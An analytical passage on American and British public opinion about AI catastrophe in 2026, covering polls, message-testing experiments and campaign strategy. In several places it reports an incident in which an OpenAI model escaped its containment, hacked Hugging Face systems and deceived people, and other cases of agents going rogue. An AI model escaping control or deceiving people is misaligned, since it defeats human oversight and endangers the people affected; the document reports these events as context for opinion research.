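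The parties' standing on AI depends on how pollsters ask the question. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, from late September, registered voters were asked which party would do better, and the Democrats led by 42% to 29%. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it. A lead on such a question may show little more than which party people generally dislike less. The Democrats led on all seven issues in the poll, although 69% of voters disapproved of the party's work in Congress.

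Distrust of AI companies isn't limited to the United States. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the AI giants.

### What distrust does to a warning

Distrust of company leaders should add to fear of concentrated power, but could raise or lower fear of catastrophe. These leaders are among the best-known people warning about catastrophe, so people who distrust them may dismiss the warnings as advertising.

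Some evidence suggests that distrust and fear of catastrophe go together. In the Gallup poll, 35% of Republicans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, more than any other political group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 44% of conservatives are worried about this, compared with 61% of liberals. But the two groups were about equally worried in 2023, so party politics since then may explain the difference better than trust does.

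In Quinnipiac's March poll, the people who said they knew least about AI trusted it less than the most knowledgeable group did, but they also worried about it less. Among those who said they knew hardly anything about AI, 44% hardly ever trusted the information it produces and 31% were very concerned about AI. Among those who said they knew a great deal, the figures were 25% and 50%. This suggests that distrust doesn't always raise fear, perhaps because people who distrust a chatbot's answers may simply ignore it.

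The best evidence that people suspect the industry's motives is Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults in which 43% thought industry-drafted regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies and 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. Opponents of California's AI safety bills similarly charged that such laws protect large companies. But Verasight asked about regulations, and a person can believe a company wrote a rule to hurt its rivals and still think the danger is real.

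Distrust of AI company leaders can have led at most 25% of adults to dismiss the danger, because only that many were unconcerned in the September poll. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% of adults, or nearly two-thirds of those who distrusted the leaders, fell into both groups. Distrust could still have made some people less worried than they would otherwise have been.

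A distrusted person's warning may be more persuasive when it seems to go against that person's own interests. In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), students read arguments that supposedly came from either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that the courts should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more, which would be bad for him.

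Company leaders who ask for limits on their own products could benefit in the same way. Asking to slow down seems to hurt their own business, so even people who distrust them may believe the warning. The effect should disappear if people decide that the limits would mainly hurt smaller competitors, or that talk of dangerous AI attracts investors. A survey could test this by asking people why they think company leaders give such warnings, then comparing the answers with how worried they are.

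### Support for outside control

Most people supported independent safety standards, whether they feared humans or machines more. This follows from the 86% support across the whole sample. Even if all 14% who didn't support the standards had been among the 33% who feared agents more, 19 of those 33 points would still have been supporters. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (Civita, 2026) reports that 81% also put safety above staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

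This support seems to hold when a poll mentions foreign competition. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News survey in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries such as China. But neither poll included a downside to caution that respondents would notice themselves, such as a higher bill or a lost job.

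The public wants outsiders to have real power over companies, much as Slovic's students trusted a plant more when local residents could close it. Verasight found that 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% favoured letting the federal government block a risky one. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll in which eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

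Americans agree much less about who those outsiders should be. Balara found little consensus among voters on who should regulate AI. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger regulation, cites a poll in which voters trusted the states over the federal government by more than three to one. Quinnipiac described the standards only as independent, so respondents could imagine whichever body they trusted most. Support may fall below 86% once a bill names a particular agency.

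## Experiments on which warnings move people

Quinnipiac and other pollsters recorded what people already think about AI, but campaigners for laws against AI catastrophe also want to know which arguments would get someone to sign a petition or write to a politician. In two tests of such arguments, one American and one British, warnings of human extinction came last. The American researchers think this is partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, but their results fit that explanation badly.

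### Eighteen messages, four at a time

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested its messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe writing three messages of similar length on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

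A simple way to score such choices is to count how often people picked a message as most compelling, subtract how often they picked it as least compelling, and divide by how often they saw it. Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once:

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30% |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15% |
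| Weapons | 20 | 30 | −10% |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −35% |

Respondents in the Seismic test have to choose between messages, so they can't give them all the same high rating, as many did in the Bryson Gillette survey. But the scores only compare messages with each other. The table would look the same whether all 100 people would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages or none would. The test shows that people preferred the jobs messages to the extinction messages, but not that the jobs messages worked or that the extinction messages failed.

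Each theme's average also came from just three messages. One line about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real did so badly that it pulled the mental health theme's average down from about zero. Better writing might likewise have helped the existential risk theme, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

### Weapons did better than extinction

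Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children came next, and all three did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

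Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of catastrophe. Their results on weapons complicate that advice, because a weapon of mass destruction built with AI could also cause a catastrophe. The researchers suggest that worries about global security raised the weapons scores that month. People may also find a weapon more believable than an AI takeover. Similarly, in YouGov's 2023 poll, more people worried about nuclear extinction than about AI extinction.

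None of the six themes tested was about concentrated power itself, so the test doesn't show whether the gap in YouGov's polls would carry over to persuasion. The closest theme was inequality, which also did poorly, though it was the favourite of 25- to 34-year-olds. That is some evidence against expecting warnings about concentrated power to work better, but inequality isn't the same as lasting control.

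### What moved people in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, went further and measured whether people acted. According to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its director had sought funding for the research by arguing that hardly anyone had studied how to turn concern about AI into action. The lab then tested 11 arguments, including surveillance, biased algorithms and extinction by a superintelligent AI, in a randomised trial of 3,467 people. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* reports that the argument about environmental damage increased people's willingness to act the most, and the argument about extinction increased it the least.

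*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives some of the scores from the trial, which took place in March 2026:

| Argument | Willingness to act (index) |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index is relative, in which case a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. By the end, over a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

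The two tests had similar results on extinction even though they used different methods in different countries, which makes that finding more convincing than either test alone. Their results differed more on which warning to use instead. Warnings about jobs won in the United States but scored well below warnings about the environment in Britain. Seismic had no environmental theme, so its winner might have come second on a longer list.

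Frightening people also seems to be different from getting them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that, in research by the same lab, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. In the trial, however, anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety.

People need someone to blame to feel angry, which might favour messages about concentrated power. *UK Compass* played five policy messages to people who rated them from moment to moment. The messages that did best named who was responsible, what harm they were doing and what should be done about it. In the same project, the only argument tested that appealed to both Green voters and supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, was that regulation could rein in billionaires' power over technology. But the alternative was a pro-business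 argument, so this doesn't show that the argument about billionaires would have done better than a warning about rogue AI.

### Do people avoid thinking about death?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail, but they admit they have no direct evidence that any of the three applies to AI.

One explanation comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and that they respond by clinging to their existing beliefs. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone would then dismiss the warning to protect themselves.

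Researchers have had trouble replicating the evidence for this theory. In a classic 1994 experiment, Americans who had written about their own deaths more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with about 1,550 participants and didn't find the effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Defenders of the theory replied that the project had departed from its own plan, and they found an effect when they reanalysed part of the data. Even if they are right, an effect this hard to reproduce is a weak basis for deciding how to talk to the public.

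The Seismic results are a bigger problem for the idea that people turn away from AI warnings that remind them of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. When the researchers discussed children with focus groups, participants kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news coverage of such deaths in August 2025.

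Trippenbach and colleagues use the phrase "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message that most people would reject. The phrase is the title of a book that was the subject of a Harvard event on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of the attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come, and only 89 completed both surveys. But if the message made people strongly defensive, at least a few newcomers should have become less worried.

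### Do people underestimate how fast AI will improve?

Another possible reason is that people are bad at imagining exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's score on some measure doubles every six months, rising from 1 to 2 in the first half-year. Someone who expects it to keep gaining 1 point every six months will predict a score of 11 after five years, but the real score will be 1,024. Studies since the 1970s have found this mistake even among highly educated people, and a person who makes it will find a sudden AI takeover hard to believe.

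This probably explains some of the doubt about how soon AI could become dangerous, but it doesn't explain the ranking of the messages very well. Someone who underestimates AI's progress should also underestimate how many jobs it will take, yet the jobs messages came first. One possible explanation is that people can already see AI doing some office work, so they don't need to forecast its progress to worry about their jobs.

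People also don't seem to think AI is moving slowly. In the *UK Compass* survey, 65% said it was developing too fast and 2% said too slowly. But someone who says "too fast" could still greatly underestimate its speed, so it would be worth testing whether teaching people about exponential growth makes extinction messages move them more.

### Do people need to see themselves in the danger?

The third reason is that an AI takeover is remote from anyone's life. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the *self-reference effect*. A father can easily imagine his daughter becoming attached to a chatbot, but he has no experience that resembles a superintelligent machine seizing control.

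The people who responded most to a message were often not the ones in danger. Over-65s, many of them retired, responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. People without children ranked the children theme second. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that older people were thinking of their grandchildren, which is plausible and would mean that the effect reflects concern for others as much as for oneself. Clearer Thinking found that 43% of its participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

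The nuclear film *The Day After* (1983) looks like a counterexample, because it changed opinions about a war nobody had lived through. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that many had seen cities destroyed in the Second World War. That is a good reply, but it shifts the theory from personal experience to belief, since most American viewers knew that cities could be bombed but had never been bombed themselves.

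### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, asked people separately how likely AI's harms were and how much they would matter. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 participants:

| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
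| First | February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| Second | May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| Third | June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The last group read no headlines. The headlines and texts came from real news items, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across topics.

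In the third experiment, people considered existential harms much less likely than immediate ones, and thought AI less capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of both kinds of harm, if they happened, about equally. This supports the idea that people who aren't worried about AI extinction mostly doubt that it will happen. The impact ratings are odd, since human extinction ought to be far worse than biased software. The scale may have been too short to show the difference, since someone who had already given misinformation an 8 could give extinction no more than a 10.

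The experiments were meant mainly to test a common criticism of extinction warnings, that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Some critics add that this distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than their own products. If the warnings did distract people, those who read the extinction headlines should have become less concerned about immediate harms.

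The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many tests the researchers ran. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
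| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
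| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28, as it would if 28 people in every 100 moved up one point. The only result suggesting that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. If anything, the headlines may have made people slightly more worried about immediate harms too.

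This is also evidence against the theory about death, because the extinction headlines made people take the danger more seriously, not less. The result fits the low scores in the other two tests well enough, because a warning can raise someone's concern a little and still be the least compelling of four, especially if they started out thinking the danger was far-fetched.

The experiments can't rule out that extinction warnings distract institutions. A respondent can give both kinds of harm high ratings, but newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the results leave open how extinction warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

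### When a real incident replaced a warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two focus-group studies from the summer of 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened. In July, they heard an argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

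For the August groups, the firm replaced the three men with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other systems and deceived people. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to people who might have called it scaremongering a few weeks earlier.

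Engagious credits the incident, but the two rounds weren't an experiment. The August groups contained different people, and the firm had changed other parts of the script. For example, the firm now admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it called AI dehumanising instead of saying that AI makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have helped. Still, we would expect this result if disbelief is the main obstacle, and it's hard to explain if people simply avoid reminders of death.

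### From a message to a policy

Persuading someone that AI is dangerous doesn't guarantee their support for any particular rule. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement in which the speaker said AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one, or none.

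Among people who read none of the statements, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But these effects didn't consistently match the effects on support for particular policies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies.

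The study also shows that people's stated intentions can be a poor guide to what they do. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one of three petitions, but about 3% of the sample signed on the petition website. The Seismic researchers asked which messages would make people most likely to act, so their results reflect stated intentions rather than actions. Social Change Lab got a much higher share of people to sign, perhaps because its participants had first spent time reading about a harm, or because signing was easier.

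People may need little persuading to support safety rules in general. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters, had people choose between mandatory safety standards and alternatives including no regulation and a ban. They chose the standards every time. Support for oversight held up when the pollsters paired most options with the strongest objection to each and tried several wordings. Engagious tested six policies, including federal testing of AI systems and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, and found that people backed all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

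If so, the right message matters mostly for making people care enough about AI testing to vote on it, since most already think testing is a good idea. None of these studies measured votes, and none directly compared a message about lasting control by a few people with one about catastrophe.

### Asking for one thing to get another

Suppose a campaign tells parents that a bill will protect their children from harmful chatbots. Every statement in its leaflet is true, but the organisers mainly care about a clause that makes companies test whether their most powerful models could escape human control. A mother who signs the petition for her son's sake doesn't know this, and the organisers keep it from her because they expect her to lose interest if they tell her.

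One objection is that this treats her as a tool. It could also backfire, because opponents of the bill would be eager to reveal that a child-safety campaign was really about killer robots. If campaigners lost the public's trust that way, people might not believe them about the real danger either.

The campaign may also win the wrong rules, because people tend to demand solutions to the problem they have heard about. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, people who read the pessimistic statement about jobs were clearly keener on a robot tax than people who read the optimistic one. Such a tax might help workers, but wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Some other rules overlap more:

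| Rule | Effect on the everyday harm | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits for companion chatbots | Protects children | Almost none |
| Limits on large data centres | Protects local water and power | Small, if companies build elsewhere |
| Independent tests before release | Depends on whether they cover harm to children | Depends on whether they cover dangerous abilities |
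| Protection for whistleblowers | Helps reveal hidden harms | Helps reveal hidden dangers |

A campaign against a data centre can succeed for local residents without making the company's AI safer. Residents of Zeewolde, a small Dutch town, fought a huge data centre that Meta wanted to build there, and the company gave up in 2022. The Netherlands then restricted the largest data centres to two sites.

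Trippenbach and colleagues think anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability for companies, all of which could later cover catastrophic risks. But they warn that a campaign built on this anger could stop at parental controls, which might satisfy the public without giving the government any new ability to oversee AI. They therefore want campaigners to present each harm as a sign that AI needs broader regulation.

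*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British precedent. After the death of Molly Russell, a schoolgirl whom Instagram's algorithm had shown harmful content, public anger helped produce the Online Safety Act. The law went well beyond the original case, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. This shows that a law's scope can expand after it passes, but here it expanded to other kinds of harmful content. A regulator that checks what chatbots tell teenagers doesn't automatically gain the staff or powers to check whether a model can help design a virus.

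The best reply to the charge of dishonesty is that campaigners don't have to hide anything. The script Engagious recommends starts with jobs, children and privacy, moves on to the Hugging Face incident, then openly describes catastrophe and people using AI to control others before asking for rules. After hearing all of that, a mother can support independent testing for her son's sake, while another listener supports it because he fears extinction. People often back the same law for different reasons, and that isn't misleading if everyone knows what the law does. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that being open about catastrophe won't make people care less about present harms.

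Openness could make a leaflet less persuasive. A focus group will sit through a long script, but a leaflet might have room for only one message, and people found the extinction message least compelling. Openness also doesn't guarantee that the mother will defend the part of the law that matters most for preventing catastrophe. If companies offer to keep the protections for children in return for dropping the tests for dangerous abilities, she may think that's a fair deal. Campaigners could make that deal harder to strike by asking for a single independent body to test for both child safety and dangerous abilities, so that abolishing it would leave her son unprotected too.

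## Autumn 2026, when fear of AI catastrophe rose

In July 2026, warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not convince Engagious' conservative focus groups. By mid-September all three had publicly called for slower AI development, and President Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax. Polls that month found that most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and that liberals were much more worried than conservatives. Concern had probably risen since the spring. But in the November midterm elections hardly any voters named AI as their main issue, and candidates who raised it talked mostly about data centres, jobs and electricity bills.

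### Warnings, a "hoax" and a task force

The Hugging Face hack that horrified Engagious' August focus groups was one of several incidents that year in which AI agents went rogue. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that the leaders of all the major AI companies then called for a slowdown and urgent federal legislation.

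On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He also wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. By contrast, Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

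Within a month the White House was treating the danger more seriously. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the administration set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. That same week Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risks that would cover control of the models themselves.

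Trump's tone on AI regulation changed more than his policy. In early November, Reuters reported that he had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

### What the autumn polls asked

Politico's poll caught opinion in the middle of this argument. The British firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives their answers about the risk that advanced AI could do so:

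| Risk that AI could destroy humanity | Share |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Any other answer | 37% |

In the same poll, 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits.

The 17% may be too high. In a comparison of American surveys, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) warns against online polls that anyone can sign up for. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. If Public First's respondents were volunteers, careless answers could have inflated the share choosing "almost certain" in the same way. That might explain why the same share of Trump and Harris voters,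 17%, chose it, though the two groups disagreed about the risk overall. But a Quinnipiac telephone poll later that month found 73% concerned about human survival, so online volunteers can't account for the widespread worry.

Other pollsters asked about milder outcomes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development but not stop it. In early October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow. Just under half considered competing with China, Trump's main argument against slowing down, highly important. Keeping AI under human control mattered to far more people.

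Roser's comparison, published in November, covers five surveys with random samples. All five found more people negative about AI than positive. In one, by Pew, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Four of the five took place between March and July, so they show that Americans were already more negative than positive about AI before the September warnings, but not whether the warnings changed anything.

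### How much fear rose

In May, 71% told Economist/YouGov pollsters that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%. The seven-point difference isn't evidence that concern fell, because the two pollsters recruit their respondents differently.

The best evidence of a rise comes from YouGov, which has followed concern about AI causing the end of humanity since 2023:

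| | 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 points |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 point |

These figures cover more than three years, so they don't show how much of the change came in the autumn. But the spring poll found 45% of all Americans concerned. If liberals, conservatives and everyone else each made up a third of the September sample, a national figure of 45% would mean that only 30% of everyone else were concerned, far fewer than among conservatives. That seems unlikely, so national concern had probably risen since the spring.

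General opinion of AI had hardly moved in the months before. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March and again in June and July, with identical questions and mostly the same people:

| | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 42% | 39% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
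| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |

Only the change in views on data centres was too large to be due to chance. So by the summer, many Americans had turned against data centres without expecting AI itself to do more damage than before.

Concern also grew in Britain, where YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings in September. American party politics therefore can't fully explain the rise.

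Nobody seems to have measured whether fear of concentrated power rose at the same time. In YouGov's polls, concern about the power of technology companies didn't change in the year to spring 2026. In YouGov's February and March survey on technology in general, 76% were concerned about its effect on government surveillance. If these worries stayed level in the autumn, the gap between fear of power and fear of extinction narrowed. But they may have risen too, because when a few executives ask the government to slow down a technology that could kill everyone, they also remind people how much they control.

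It is also unclear whether the rise lasted. No poll from November or early December seems to have repeated a September question about extinction. On 5 November YouGov repeated a question from its spring poll, *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). In the spring, 46% expected negative effects and 31% positive ones. But a person can expect negative effects because of job losses without fearing extinction.

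Even a poll showing continued fear in November would have been a poor test of whether the fear would last, because the warnings hadn't stopped. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes growing alarm in AI policy circles that month, after reports that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Demand for flood insurance takes years to fade after a flood, so fear of AI could also hold steady for a few months and fade later. It would be useful for YouGov to ask Britons again, once news coverage has died down, whether AI ending all human life is a realistic prospect, as it did on 10 September.

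### How news of a hack becomes a national worry

*The Social Amplification of Risk*, a 1988 paper by the geographer Roger Kasperson and colleagues, proposed a general explanation for such rises in fear. It builds on the idea that people treat some accidents, such as Three Mile Island, as signals of worse to come. Journalists, scientists, officials and campaigners pick up the signal, choose which parts to repeat, and make it sound more or less alarming. Kasperson and colleagues call them "amplification stations".

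According to this account, a signal grows stronger when coverage is heavy, experts dispute the facts in public, reports are dramatic, and the words used have frightening associations. The public reaction then has effects such as lawsuits, new rules and lost sales, which make more news. Stations can also weaken a signal, so that people ignore a serious danger. Calling a fear amplified therefore doesn't mean it is exaggerated.

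Much of what happened in 2026 fits. A hack at one company led to national coverage, and the people who built the technology argued with the president about what it meant. The Express Tribune reported Politico's poll on the same day as the news that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the hack. People drew their associations from popular culture. When the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, about AI, he brought up *The Terminator* and said "people relate to that", but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

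This theory can fit almost any result, because it can say that the stations amplified the signal if fear rises and weakened it if fear falls. A stricter test would measure how much people had heard before measuring how worried they were. The Annenberg surveys include a suitable question. In the summer, 76% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 78% in the spring, so attention wasn't growing before the autumn. If the September warnings worked as Kasperson and colleagues suggest, that figure should have risen afterwards, and worry should have risen most among the people who heard more.

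Amplification alone also doesn't explain why conservatives were no more worried than in 2023. They had heard about the rogue agents too, unless their news sources gave the story much less attention.

### Why liberals and conservatives moved apart

People who can't judge a danger for themselves often rely on *cues* from leaders they trust. After hearing Trump call the danger a hoax, a Republican may decide not to worry, while a Democrat may decide the danger is real because Trump denies it.

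The polls show a party difference of some kind both before and after Trump's remark:

| Poll | What counted as worry | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | Democrats 51% | Republicans 50% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | A technology will end the human race | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% |
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | Democrats 56% | Republicans 49% |
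| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk to humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | Democrats about 75% | Republicans about 50% |

Only the two Pew rows use the same question, so the table doesn't measure how quickly the parties moved apart. Pew's 2025 figures appear in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of Pew's text, and its 2026 figures appear in Roser's comparison. The gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 7 over that year. Trump's September remark can't explain that growth, or why the leaders' warnings didn't convince conservatives in Engagious' July focus groups.

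The remark could still have widened the division. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a 24-point difference in the Economist/YouGov poll, the largest in September, and that poll took place a few days after Trump spoke. But "very serious" is a more demanding answer than "moderate", and the parties may differ more about strong worries than mild ones. Trump also didn't persuade most of his own voters in Politico's poll, though some of them answered before they could have heard him.

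AI company leaders were also warning of catastrophe, and people seem to have believed them more than their reputations would suggest. About half of Politico's respondents thought that leaders who warned AI could kill humanity believed it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In another poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60% of voters thought the executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Since most Americans distrust these leaders, many must believe the warnings despite that distrust, perhaps because the leaders seem to be arguing against their own interests.

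Another explanation is that people worry more about a dangerous technology when the other party runs the government. Pew found that Republicans had been more concerned about AI than Democrats since 2021, when Joe Biden became president. After Trump returned to office, the parties were equally concerned by June 2025, and a year later Democrats were more concerned. A Democrat who thinks AI needs firm regulation has reason to worry more when the president opposes regulation.

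On this view, conservatives ought to have become less worried under Trump, but YouGov found almost no change. Alarming news could have cancelled out the effect. These two accounts of the YouGov figures would give exactly the same result:

| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| **First account:** only liberals respond to the warnings | +19 | 0 |
| Chance variation | 0 | −1 |
| **Second account:** alarming news worries everyone | +9 | +9 |
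| The change of president | +10 | −10 |
| **Total change in either account** | **+19** | **−1** |

In the first account, warnings about AI have no effect on conservatives. In the second, they work equally well on everyone, and conservative concern could jump as soon as a Democrat becomes president. The difference matters to anyone who wants lasting support for AI laws, but we can't tell from the YouGov series which account is closer to the truth.

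Researchers could test whether Trump's "hoax" remark makes Republicans worry less. They could tell a random half of a group of Republicans about the Hugging Face hack, and tell the other half about both the hack and the remark. If the second half worried less, the remark would be the reason.

### Could fear of AI become a party badge?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan studied why Americans divide sharply over some dangers, such as climate change, but not others. His theory of *cultural cognition* is that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit the values of their own group. A rancher's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but he could lose friends over the wrong one. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that people who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided over climate change along cultural lines. Kahan suggests that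 they use these skills to defend what their group already believes.

Most dangers never divide people in this way, and whether one does can depend on how people first hear about it. Kahan compares two vaccines against viruses that can spread through sex. American children began getting the hepatitis B vaccine with little political conflict, but the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) caused a bitter dispute in the 2000s, after its manufacturer lobbied states to require it for schoolgirls. Many parents first heard about the HPV vaccine from politicians and activists instead of their own doctors.

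Many Americans heard about rogue AI agents through a public argument between the president and his opponents. A year earlier, fear of AI hadn't been a sign of party loyalty. In Clearer Thinking's October 2025 study of 16 concerns, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. A model that included politics and demographic traits explained only 8% of the differences in people's overall concern. Political groups could still have differed in their concern about superintelligence alone, which the overall score wouldn't show.

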